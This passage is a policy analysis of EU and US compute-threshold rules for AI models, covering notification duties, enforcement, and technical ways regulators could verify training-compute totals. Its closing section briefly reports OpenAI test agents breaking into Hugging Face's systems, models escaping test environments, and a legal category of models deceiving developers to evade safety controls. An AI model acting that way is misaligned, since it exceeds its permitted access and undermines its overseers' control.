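The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary way to show compliance, includes a form for this documentation. Besides training compute, a provider has to record the energy used for training and the computing used for inference on a benchmark, each to two significant figures. It reports the number of parameters to the same precision to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, but gives national authorities only a range. A provider may enter "N/A" for energy if it can't estimate the figure because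 a cloud company withholds essential information.

Companies that sign the Code must update the documentation when the model changes and keep the old versions for ten years after the model reaches the market. An official could therefore compare the estimate at release with the total after two more years of reinforcement learning.

The AI Office sees a provider's documentation only if it asks, and it may ask only for the items it strictly needs. A provider that calculates 9.4 × 10^24 records the number in its files and sends nothing. The Commission automatically receives figures from providers that say they are above the threshold, but it has to seek out doubtful figures just below it.

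### Requests, evaluations and fines

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can demand the documentation and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. That wording seems broad enough to cover chip logs, cloud bills and token counts. The provider must answer, and remains responsible for errors even if its lawyers sent the reply.

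If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows it to request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and to appoint independent experts. Running the finished model can show what it is able to do, but not how many operations were used to train it. Source code might show the training method, but the Office would still need the records of the training run.

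Neither article authorises visits to the company. Mondaq describes a power to inspect premises and interview people, but that power applies to AI systems that the AI Office supervises, such as a chatbot built by the company that made the underlying model. It is unclear whether inspectors investigating the chatbot could also examine the model's training records.

The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, so one with €100 million could pay up to 15% of a year's revenue. A company with €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. The Commission decides on the fine itself, after giving the provider its preliminary findings and a chance to respond. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

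The European Commission's *Article 101* allows a fine only if the provider acted "intentionally or negligently". One of the four grounds for a fine is supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. This ground appears in the same point as requests under Article 91, so it clearly covers a false reply to a request. It less clearly covers a false number in a notification that the provider sent without being asked, though the Commission could still treat that as a breach of Article 52.

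The Commission can also require a provider to reduce risks or take a model off the market. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that on 11 September a Commission spokesman raised the possibility of a recall after incidents involving OpenAI's agents. The spokesman was answering a question about dangerous behaviour, but a recall over a miscounted training run would be hard to justify as proportionate.

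### What the Commission has asked for

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents AI providers in the EU and dealt with the Office directly. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August.

Mondaq describes two sets of requests. The first, sent to developers, covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models in use. The second covered copyright and the required public summaries of training data, and went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary nor talked informally with the AI Office. In October, the Arabic-language news site Arab48 reported that the Commission was reviewing the replies and that Chinese companies had received requests.

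Mondaq mentions no question about training compute. But Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their heavier duties, so the Office must already have had a view on which providers those were. It may have relied on notifications, public estimates or both.

The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead a company's lawyers. Under the Act's rules for AI systems, as Mondaq explains, nobody has to answer a simple request, although a false answer can lead to a fine. Article 91 gives providers of general-purpose models no such option, so a provider that ignored a request because of its title would risk a fine.

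Officials can also learn of a wrong figure from a company's own staff. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that the Commission has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. An engineer who knew the true token count could give the AI Office a reason to ask for the records.

### The American states don't ask for the number

SB 53 requires a transparency report for each new frontier model, covering matters such as its release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report, and regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally. Developers do not have to state in any of these documents how many operations the training took.

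A published report shows that the developer believes the law covers it. A developer that believes its model is below the 10^26-operation threshold publishes no report, and the state has no procedure for reviewing that judgement.

New York and Illinois, which followed California, most likely leave the calculation to the developer too. New York also requires large developers to register, but a company registers only after deciding that it qualifies. Illinois's annual audit has the same limitation, because a company that wrongly calculates its total as 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold, will not hire an auditor who could correct the mistake.

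In California, only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. The penalties apply to large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million. A start-up with revenue of $100 million that trained a model using 2 × 10^26 operations has to publish a transparency report, but SB 53 sets no penalty if it doesn't. In New York, the Attorney General also brings the case, and the maximum for a first violation is also $1 million.

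These penalties are small for the companies concerned. At Heim and Koessler's prices, 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, so one maximum penalty in California is less than 2% of that. A company is more likely to comply to protect its reputation, or because it already publishes similar documents, than to avoid a penalty.

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. A company that publicly understated its compute might not break this rule, because a count of operations isn't a statement about risk. The Attorney General would have a better case if the company used the false number to argue that its model was too weak to be dangerous. Even then, the rule exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

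### The federal rule that never took effect

In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, proposed a rule that would have required regular reports nationwide. The rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models and Computing Clusters*, would have carried out the reporting section of President Biden's executive order.

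Every quarter, a company would have had to tell the Bureau whether it was carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned to within six months. The same would have applied to acquiring or building a computing cluster that could exceed 10^20 operations per second and had a network faster than 300 gigabits per second, three times the speed in the order. The Bureau would then have sent questions on the subjects listed in the order, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. The Bureau estimated that no more than 15 companies were above the thresholds.

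The proposal handled some details of counting better than the order did. It excluded sparsity from a cluster's speed, so a company couldn't quote the higher speed that chips reach by skipping zeros. But its training threshold applied to each run rather than to the model, so a developer could have argued that two runs of 6 × 10^25 operations on the same model needed no report.

The Bureau based the rule on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government collect information from industry. Under the Act, anyone who wilfully fails to report can face a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. Prosecutors would have had to prove that the failure was deliberate, so an honest miscalculation would not have been a crime.

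The public could comment until 11 October 2024. The Bureau had not issued a final rule when President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, and the proposal never took effect. California's plan for quarterly reports on how companies divide their computing would revive part of the idea at the state level.

### A run that passes the threshold unexpectedly

Suppose a company plans a run of 9 × 10^24 operations on 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, which takes a little over 26 days. It doesn't notify the Commission. On day 24 the model is still improving quickly, so the staff decide to train it for another week. They now know that the total will reach about 1.14 × 10^25. The run passes the threshold on day 30 and ends on day 34, but the notification isn't due until day 38. The company can therefore obey the law and still finish training before it notifies the Commission.

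If the notification came on day 41, the Commission would have to prove when the company knew. A message from day 24 about the extra week would be enough. Without one, the Commission could count the two weeks from day 30, when the total passed 10^25, because Article 52 also starts the period when the model meets the requirement. The deadline would then be day 44, and the notification would be on time.

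The guidelines are stricter than the Act about when a provider must notify the Commission. They call for notification as soon as the provider can "reasonably foresee" that it is reasonably likely to pass the threshold, so the Commission could rely on what the provider should have known. The Act's phrase "becomes known" gives weaker support for that reading, and a court might require proof that the provider actually knew.

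Slow growth in training compute is easier to miss. A model released at 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP may pass the threshold after a year of small rounds of reinforcement learning, each run by a different team. A company that never added up the compute from these rounds would have trouble denying negligence, since under the guidelines it should monitor the total throughout.

In California, a developer that unexpectedly passes 10^26 operations does not have to notify anyone. It must still publish a transparency report when it deploys the model, which could be difficult if it learns its true total only days before. To show that the law already applied during training, the Attorney General would need planning documents or chip reservations showing that the developer intended to exceed 10^26.

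### An honest estimate that proves too low

A provider estimates 8.5 × 10^24 operations, documents its method and doesn't notify the Commission. A later review finds that the total was 1.05 × 10^25. The error is 24% of the estimate, within the 30% that the Commission allows.

The model still had systemic risk from the moment it passed the threshold, because the presumption depends on the actual total. The Commission needs to prove only that total to enforce the heavier duties after the review. To fine the developer for the months before the review, it would also have to prove intent or negligence, and a careful estimate within the Commission's margin is good evidence against both.

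The margin isn't a complete defence, because it appears in the guidelines rather than the Act and covers only an estimate that reflects the provider's best judgement. Suppose the design formula gave 8.5 × 10^24 and the company's chip records gave 1.1 × 10^25. If the company filed the lower figure without looking into the difference, the Commission could plausibly call that negligent. If a message showed that staff picked the lower figure to avoid notifying, the Commission could call that choice intentional.

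Once the provider knows the true total, it can no longer rely on good faith and should notify within two weeks, even if the model has been on sale for a year.

SB 53 doesn't require intent or negligence for a large developer to be penalized for failing to publish a required document. The penalty depends on the violation's severity, so a court could treat an honest mistake mildly. The Attorney General would first have to prove that the total exceeded 10^26 operations. In an ordinary civil case, that means showing it is more likely than not, which is difficult if the only evidence is an outside estimate of 1.1 × 10^26 that could be wrong by a factor of two.

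### A developer that keeps no records

In the EU, a provider usually can't avoid liability by having no records, because missing documentation is itself a violation. The Commission would have to prove that the model is general-purpose and that the provider intentionally or negligently failed to document it. It can show that the model is general-purpose by using it for a wide range of tasks, without knowing the total compute.

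Open models may be an exception. According to the European Commission, a provider that releases its model under a free and open licence, without charging for it, may not have to keep technical documentation for the authorities. The exemption ends if the model has systemic risk, but that usually depends on the compute that the documentation would have recorded. A developer of an open model near 10^25 operations could sincerely believe it was exempt and keep no figures, and nobody could then show that it was wrong. This could matter for a model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which used about 9.4 × 10^24 operations in pre-training, if its licence meets the conditions. The guidelines expect every provider to document its estimate, but they aren't binding.

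In such a case, the Commission can also designate the model because of what it can do or how widely people use it, without establishing the compute. The duties would then start only when the Commission notified the provider, so they would not apply to the earlier period.

SB 53 doesn't require a developer to keep records of its compute. If a developer kept none, the Attorney General would have to reconstruct the total from other evidence, such as cloud invoices or testimony from engineers, and couldn't seek a penalty for the missing records.

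### The number as a trade secret

Developers have reasons to keep their compute secret. A competitor that knows a model's size and total compute can work out roughly how much data its developer used.

In the EU, a provider can cite secrecy to keep the figure from the public, but not from the Commission. Article 91 has no exemption for trade secrets, but Article 78 requires the officials who receive the information to keep it confidential and protect it against cyberattacks. If a provider refused to give the figure, the Commission would have to prove that it had made a valid request, that the deadline had passed, and that the refusal was intentional or negligent. A written refusal on grounds of secrecy would prove that the refusal was intentional.

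The Commission's list of what providers must give to companies that build on their models includes the architecture, the parameters and information about the training data, but not the training compute. A company that fine-tunes a model may therefore be unable to calculate a third of the original model's training compute, and may have to use the Commission's much lower fixed limits instead.

California lets developers remove trade secrets from the documents they publish. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Developers don't have to include training compute in those documents, so they can leave it out without giving a reason or keeping a version that includes it.

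## Can a regulator check a developer's figure?

Samar Ansari's April 2026 feasibility study, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the United States and Britain had all relied on developers' own compute totals, with no independent technical way to check them or to confirm that developers had disclosed every relevant run.

Ansari also rated 20 mechanisms for monitoring computing, verifying claims about it or enforcing limits on it. They came from papers published between 2022 and 2026, with overlapping proposals merged. Ansari rated each one as deployable now, near-term (needing engineering work but no fundamental research), in need of research and development, or speculative, and took the more cautious view where papers disagreed. The ratings are one author's reading of published work, and Ansari did not survey experts, so they are a better guide to which mechanisms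 are closest to use than to exactly when each will be ready.

### Job logs and cloud bills

The simplest check uses records that data centres already keep. A cloud company bills its customers by the type and number of chips and the hours they ran. The software that assigns work to the chips also logs when each job started and stopped. The study rates this check as deployable now.

A cloud company's bill is fairly strong evidence, because the company has its own reasons to get it right and a regulator can compare it with the payment. Logs from a developer's own data centre are weaker evidence, since the developer could edit them.

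Neither bills nor job logs show whether the chips were training a model or serving customers. The logs often include labels, but the developer's staff write those labels. Logs can also reveal the names and timing of unreleased projects, while bills reveal little beyond spending.

### Comparing the total with the chip-hours

Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^25 operations on H100 chips, using 16-bit numbers and reaching 40% utilisation. The training takes 14 million chip-hours, which appear on the developer's cloud bills. At full speed, the chips could have performed 5 × 10^25 operations in that time. A regulator can divide the reported total by that maximum to find the implied utilisation.

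| Reported total | Understated by | Implied utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^25 | nothing | 40% |
| 1.4 × 10^25 | 30% | 28% |
| 1 × 10^25 | 50% | 20% |
| 9 × 10^24 | 55% | 18% |
| 5 × 10^24 | 75% | 10% |

Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the usual utilisation range for language models, so this developer could leave out half its operations before the implied utilisation fell below that range. To get below the EU threshold, it would have to leave out slightly more than half, which should prompt questions. But if the true total were 1.3 × 10^25, a report of 9 × 10^24 would imply 28% utilisation, which is within the usual range. The check works well against large understatements but poorly against small ones near the threshold, where developers have most to gain from them.

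Better evidence about utilisation makes the check much more precise. If performance logs show that utilisation stayed between 38% and 42% throughout, the total must be between 1.9 and 2.1 × 10^25, and the regulator would notice an understatement of more than 5%. The regulator also has to know the numerical precision, because 8-bit training would halve every percentage in the table.

The developer could still explain a low figure by claiming that it used 7.7 million of the hours to serve customers. The other 6.3 million hours, at 40% utilisation, would give 9 × 10^24 operations. The regulator can't disprove this from the bills, so it would have to check the records of customers' requests, or the revenue from them, to judge whether customers could have used that much computing.

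### Reports from cloud companies

A regulator could also ask cloud companies to identify their largest customers and report how much computing each one uses. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which a cloud company adds up each customer's chip-hours and issues a warning when the total reaches set fractions of a legal threshold. The company wouldn't need to see the customer's code or data.

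The choice of warning level matters because utilisation varies. An H100 working at full speed on 16-bit numbers takes 2.8 million hours to perform 10^25 operations, so a customer with fewer hours can't have reached the EU threshold on those chips at that precision. At 40% utilisation, the same work takes 7 million hours. A warning at 2.8 million hours would flag every customer that could have passed the threshold, along with many that hadn't. For 8-bit training, the level would have to be 1.4 million hours.

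The study rates customer identification as near-term. A cloud company can easily check its own customers, but someone has to combine the reports from many companies. A developer that owns its chips has no cloud company to report on it. Spreading training over many sites also weakens any check that relies on detecting one large cluster.

President Biden's executive order required American cloud companies to verify foreign customers and report when those customers trained large models. The study cites this as evidence that such reporting is workable, but notes that nobody has tested how accurate the reports would be if customers tried to mislead the companies.

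Software can help identify what the chips are doing. Researchers have trained programs to recognise AI training from patterns in power use, network traffic and chip activity, with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Even at that accuracy, many flags will be wrong when training jobs are rare. Suppose a cloud company runs 1,000 large jobs, 50 of which are AI training, and the program is equally accurate on both kinds. It will correctly flag about 48 training jobs and wrongly flag about 48 others. Nobody has systematically tested such programs on customers who try to disguise their work. The programs may also misclassify reinforcement learning, which mixes training with generating text.

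These reports intrude on privacy more than bills do because a third party passes on information about its customers' business. Transfers of customer data between the EU and the United States would raise further legal problems.

### Chip inventories and electricity

A regulator that knows how many chips a company owns can work out the most computing the company could have done. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examine how well outsiders can find those chips. They sorted the measures in eight proposals for international agreements by what each would do, then estimated the size of data centre at which the measures for finding hidden chips stop working. They considered only technical limits, not legal or commercial ones.

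Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners. But it had identified the buildings for only 15% of the chips, in a survey limited to large sites. After allowing for owners that further work could identify, they estimate that around a million chips are unaccounted for, though not necessarily because anybody is hiding them. A developer with a million chips as fast as an H100 could perform 10^26 operations in about three days at 40% utilisation.

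Satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 H100s, because their large cooling towers are unusual on buildings of that size. A centre with 1,000 H100s is harder to identify because its cooling equipment is much like a hotel's. In one test, an image-recognition program found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10-megawatt limit comes from a single public analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

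A regulator can also check the figure against electricity use. Ten thousand H100s at 40% utilisation reach 10^25 operations in about 29 days, using roughly 7,000 megawatt-hours. If a developer reported 14,000 megawatt-hours and 9 × 10^24 operations on the EU's documentation form, an official should ask for an explanation, because H100s would normally perform about 2 × 10^25 operations with that much electricity. The gap would be larger if the developer had used newer chips, which do more work with the same energy.

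A power meter can't distinguish AI training from weather simulation or other heavy computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates power monitoring as deployable now for rough detection, but found no published study of how often it would mistake other work for training. It rates chip registers, which would track each chip from manufacture to disposal, as near-term. Both methods reveal the size of a company's operations but almost nothing about its models.

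### Counters and signed records from the chips

If a chip counted its own operations, a regulator would not have to guess utilisation. The H100 already has counters for floating-point operations, memory use and power, but NVIDIA designed them to help engineers find faults. Anyone who can change the chip's built-in software might be able to change the readings.

Engineers have proposed two stronger designs. One scatters thousands of small security circuits across the chip. Ten thousand of them, with 40,000 transistors each, would use only about 0.5% of an H100's transistors. The other design puts a separate processor in a sealed case beside the chip to monitor all data going in and out. This processor is easier to protect from tampering, but it might slow the chip, and nobody has published a measurement of how much.

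The chip would also have to sign the reading with a secret key built in by the manufacturer, so that a regulator could confirm that the reading came from that chip and that nobody had altered it. The H100 can already sign some records about the software it runs. According to the study, this protection didn't yet cover jobs that use several chips together, as all large training runs do, but NVIDIA planned to extend it.

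Even a perfect counter wouldn't produce the legal total, because it would count serving as well as training. It would also count recomputed steps, which can raise the reading by a third and which providers in the EU are allowed to leave out. A regulator would still need job records to connect the readings from thousands of chips to one model.

Counters need to reveal only a total, so they protect confidentiality better than logs do. But the study rates governance-grade counters and signed records as requiring research and development. It cites an estimate that developing them would take 18 months to four years, and that enough of the new chips would be in use four years after that.

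### Replaying part of the run

The most demanding check repeats some of the training. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips regularly save copies of the model's parameters and store a hash of each copy. A hash is a short code calculated from the data that changes if anyone alters the data. The developer would later give inspectors a full record of the training, and they would repeat parts of the training to see whether it produces the saved parameters.

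*SciCheck* (2026) shows how this can work. The developer divides the run into segments and records the parameters at the start and end of each one, and the data used in between. It then publishes a single hash that covers many segments, so it can't change the record later. The segments to be checked are chosen at random only after the hash is published. The verifier starts from the recorded parameters, repeats the training steps and measures how far the result is from the recorded end point, relative to how much the parameters changed during the segment. It allows some difference because two machines can round numbers slightly differently.

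Checking 44 segments at random has a 99% chance of finding a false one if a tenth of them are false, but only about a 4% chance if one in a thousand is. A developer that leaves out part of its training may need to falsify only one segment to hide the omission, so a regulator should check the segments in which the parameters changed most as well as random ones.

A good record also has no gaps. In *OVIG* (2026), a similar method, each recorded interval starts where the previous one ended, so a developer could not hide extra training between them. The regulator would also have to confirm that the first recorded parameters were random numbers, not those of an existing model.

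Replaying part of a training run can be cheap compared with the training itself. Repeating 1% of a run of 2 × 10^25 operations takes 2 × 10^23 operations, which costs about $140,000 at Heim and Koessler's price. Storing the parameters is harder. *SciCheck* lets the developer delete most copies after each epoch, or full pass through the data. But a large language model may go through most of its data only once, so the developer would have to publish hashes and delete copies more than once per epoch.

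These methods prove that a particular record produced a particular model, but they don't reveal a second model that the developer never declared. They also don't reveal the computing the developer used to generate synthetic data, which counts toward the EU threshold.

They also require the developer's most valuable secrets, including its data and parameters. In theory, a cryptographic proof could show that a calculation is correct without revealing its contents, but Shavit considered such proofs too inefficient for large runs. He suggested doing the replay on a neutral computing cluster that both sides agree on. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that replay in a data centre that both sides trust could check practically every property of a run. They estimate that chips could start saving copies of the parameters within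 one to five years.

So far, replay is a research method. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, combine occasional replay with quick tests of how the model behaves at different points in training. They report that this adds little work for the developer, but they tested it on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 405B is about 200 times the size of the largest. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that existing methods have no mathematical proof of security.

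### Could an auditor certify the total?

Outside auditors could do many of these checks. In September 2026, California passed two laws about AI auditors, neither of which mentions training compute.

The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The other law creates a register of AI auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the register must open by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may offer or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering.

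A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a developer needs to comply with state law. Checking a compute total probably qualifies, because a developer can't know whether SB 53 applies to it without counting operations. Accountants would be familiar with much of the work, such as matching invoices to payments and job logs, and AB 1405 lets licensed accountants follow their own professional standards. They would need an engineer to judge the utilisation and precision.

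Registration doesn't guarantee that an auditor has those skills. SB 813's criteria concern the risks of a model "in operation", so an organisation could qualify without having examined a training run. Under AB 1405, auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist, but developers and regulators haven't agreed on one for counting compute. California could adopt a counting method such as the European Commission's.

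AB 1405 has two rules that would make a compute audit more useful. The auditor's report must describe any material gaps in the evidence, so an auditor who saw the cloud bills but not the token counts would have to disclose that. The auditor must also keep the supporting documents for at least ten years. The law's independence rules are sensible, but they bar a developer's former training engineers from auditing the runs they worked on until a year after they leave, and few outsiders would understand the records as well.

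The main weakness is that SB 813 doesn't require anyone to hire an auditor. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls the framework voluntary. According to the legislative history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version encouraged developers to take part by giving them some protection in court. If someone sued over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the evidence showed otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant in such a case but not conclusive. A developer that claims to be just below 10^26 operations therefore has little reason to pay for an audit that might prove it wrong.

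This could change. Random Lengths News reports that the recommendations California's governor published in November 2026 would require independent safety testing and verification at every stage, including training. That could include verifying the compute total, though the article doesn't mention it. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst quoted by MLex (2026), expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit".

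### Proof between states

A domestic regulator can demand records, punish false answers, and compare a developer's figures with those of a cloud company that has no reason to lie. Rival states can't rely on these methods to check each other's compliance with an agreement, because a government that wants to break it may control the cloud companies, the electricity meters and the courts. Each side therefore needs evidence that the other can't secretly change.

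The table shows how *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates the main checks, and where it considers each a strong fit.

| Check | Readiness | Strong fit for |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud records | deployable now | domestic law |
| Software that recognises training | deployable now if customers cooperate | domestic law |
| Customer identification | near-term | domestic law |
| Signed records of what chips ran | needs research and development | domestic law |
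| Physical inspection | deployable now | treaties |
| Electricity use | deployable now for rough detection | treaties |
| Chip register | near-term | treaties |
| Counters on chips | needs research and development | treaties |
| Proof of training, including replay | needs research and development | treaties |

Domestic regulators could start with the checks that are ready, so law and administration explain the lack of verification in the EU and the United States more than technology does. For treaties, only inspections and rough power monitoring are ready. Inspectors can count chips and confirm that some are switched off, but they can't watch every data centre all the time.

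According to the study, no chip is likely to withstand a determined government with a specialised laboratory. It recommends the standard that nuclear inspectors use, which is that tampering should leave traces that can be found later. Even a state would find it impractical to open and alter thousands of chips one at a time. A hidden flaw added at the factory is a greater danger because it would affect every chip.

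Timing is also a problem. Governments can demand special chips because few companies make advanced ones, but in the study's scenarios that leverage weakens sometime between 2032 and 2036. If development began in early 2027, the new chips would, by the study's estimates, come into wide use between mid-2032 and early 2035.

Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten examined specify compute thresholds. All four would ban training above a certain level, and most would also license or monitor training above a lower level.

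| Proposal | Ban above | License or monitor above |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 operations, or 10^23 in post-training | 10^22 operations, or 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 operations | not specified |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 operations, or 10^19 per second | 10^25 operations, or 10^17 per second |
| Aguirre | 10^27 operations, or 10^20 per second | 10^25 operations, or 10^18 per second |

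The second row may be too definite. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) introduces 10^25 as a figure that regulatory proposals often cite, and describes it as a trigger for closer scrutiny. It also proposes that an expert panel revise the threshold regularly as training methods improve. On the other hand, Koopmanschap worked on both papers and presumably knows what the first one meant.

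Bans with the lowest thresholds would be the hardest to verify. Satellites would probably miss a data centre with 1,000 H100s, which could perform 10^24 operations in about a month at 40% utilisation. The same data centre would take about ten months to reach 10^25 and about 80 years to reach 10^27. A ban at 10^27 would mainly require states to find data centres with 100,000 chips or more, which Koopmanschap and Barten consider difficult to hide. With a ban at 10^24, inspectors would also have to find small sites, and they would depend heavily on sales records, informants and whistleblowers to do so.

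## Do the thresholds still catch the models they were written for?

A regulator could verify every developer's compute total and still watch the wrong models if the threshold no longer separates the most capable models from the rest. Whether it still does became a public dispute in late 2026. In December, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said that most of the company's 2026 Claude models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. If he is right, most of them aren't frontier models under California's SB 53, even though Anthropic is one of the leading developers.

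David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, had made nearly the opposite point days earlier. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that on 30 November he criticised a proposed federal threshold of 10^25 operations. He reportedly said it was about 100 times too low because leading models take roughly 10^27. The article credits that figure to Sacks only in its summary line and gives it without a source in the main text, so the attribution is uncertain.

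### Why outsiders can't settle it

The two claims may not conflict. Most Claude models could be below 10^26 while Anthropic's largest one, or a competitor's, is at 10^27. McCandlish gave no totals for individual models, so nobody outside the company knows which ones are above 10^26. It matters whether Claude Mythos Preview is among them. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* reports that the model found thousands of serious security flaws in 2026, including some in every major operating system and browser. A threshold that missed several weaker models would still be useful as long as it caught this one.

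Neither man is known to have said what counting method he used. A count that leaves out reinforcement learning and synthetic data could put a model below 10^26 when a count under the European Commission's rules would put it above. But leaving them out would rarely explain a tenfold gap.

Past growth makes Sacks's figure plausible for the largest training runs. If they kept growing fourfold each year from Grok-3's estimated 4.6 × 10^26 operations in early 2025, they would have reached about 5 × 10^27 by November 2026. But a typical Claude model could have used far less computing than the largest runs.

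Anthropic's spending doesn't settle the question either. At Heim and Koessler's price, 10^27 operations cost about $700 million, and Josh You estimated that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in a single quarter. The company could have paid for such a run, but it also had a good reason to train smaller models, because they need fewer operations to answer each customer.

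Epoch AI's estimates from test scores are too rough to show whether a model is above 10^26 operations, and they tend to be too high when a developer trains unusually efficiently, as McCandlish's statement implies Anthropic does. Outsiders also can't learn much from which models get a public safety report. Anthropic was already publishing detailed reports on its models when it endorsed SB 53, so a new one doesn't show that the company thinks the model is above 10^26.

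European Commission officials may know the answer, because the notifications they receive from providers could include comparable computing totals for the leading Claude models and their rivals. But the Commission has to keep trade secrets confidential.

Both sides also stand to gain from the number they give. Anthropic has proposed a 10^25 threshold, and low totals for its models strengthen the case for a low threshold. Sacks wants to confine the rules to the very largest developers, so a high total for leading models helps his case. Either number could still be right, but these interests are a reason to want the underlying figures and method.

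### The 10^25 proposal

The number Sacks attacked appears in a policy framework Anthropic published in June 2026. Under that framework, federal rules would apply to a model only if it took more than 10^25 FLOP to train and its developer either earned more than $500 million in AI-related revenue or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

In October, Politico reported that Anthropic was showing a draft bill to members of Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* includes the company's statement that the draft represents its June proposals. In a reply quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, called it a translation of those ideas into legislative language. Sacks's description of the draft is the best evidence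 that it keeps the number 10^25. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces the start of his October post, where he warned that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

If the draft also keeps the framework's size tests, it would address part of his objection. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the framework as limited to the largest developers, with revenue and research spending both measured per year. A start-up with $50 million in revenue and a research budget of $30 million could train a model with 2 × 10^25 operations for about $14 million at Heim and Koessler's price. The model would be above the compute threshold, but the start-up would be too small for the rules to apply, as would an independent developer.

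Sacks's argument is stronger for medium-sized and growing companies. A software firm that earns $600 million from AI features and trains the same model would be covered, though the model is far from the frontier. His word "eventually" also allows for growth. A company whose AI revenue is $125 million and doubles every year would pass $500 million in a little over two years, and the price of 10^25 operations would probably fall each year.

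Raising the threshold to 10^26 would exempt that software firm's model and, on McCandlish's account, most of the Claude models of 2026. The two sides disagree about whether it is worse to cover models like the firm's or to exempt models like Claude. Better figures for training compute would help them measure how large each mistake is, but not decide which is worse.

### California's report and the Hugging Face attack

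In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. In November, California's government published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. McCandlish says the report acknowledges that the 10^26 threshold excluded incidents like this one. He also points out that Anthropic called 10^26 only a starting point when it endorsed SB 53.

The state's summary doesn't show whether this description of the report is correct. In the press release, the Governor of California justifies the new rules by pointing to dozens of incidents in which AI models escaped their test environments, and to companies' efforts to have AI build its own successors. Neither reason depends on where the threshold is.

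An incident like this one can fall outside SB 53 for either of two reasons. The first is that the models behind the agents may not count as frontier models. If training them took 10^26 operations or fewer, the reporting duty doesn't apply, but only OpenAI can say how many operations it took.

The second is the amount of harm. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. Other kinds of incident include harm from a catastrophic risk and a model deceiving its own developer to get around safety controls. A break-in that injured nobody might therefore not be reportable even if the model took 10^27 operations to train, and lowering the compute threshold wouldn't change that.

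Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's draft bill, which took its harm thresholds from California law. He argues that the Hugging Face attack wouldn't have triggered anything in the bill because it caused neither 50 deaths nor $1 billion in damage. He seems right about the government's power to block a model, but his argument is less convincing about reporting. Cimino, quoted in the same article, says the draft requires a report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems.

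A competing federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would make the answer depend on compute. The bill, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, lists loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if no one is injured. The loss of control would count as an incident if OpenAI's models took 1.1 × 10^26 operations, but not if they took 9 × 10^25.

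It isn't clear whom California's new recommendations would cover, because accounts of them describe three different groups. The press release promises baseline standards for "all AI developers". Wiblin describes ongoing oversight of every major AI company, and Jefferson Public Radio reports that developers of "large AI systems" would have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down. A rule for all developers would need no compute threshold, but it would apply to a student who fine-tunes a small model at home, so the legislature will probably need some dividing line.

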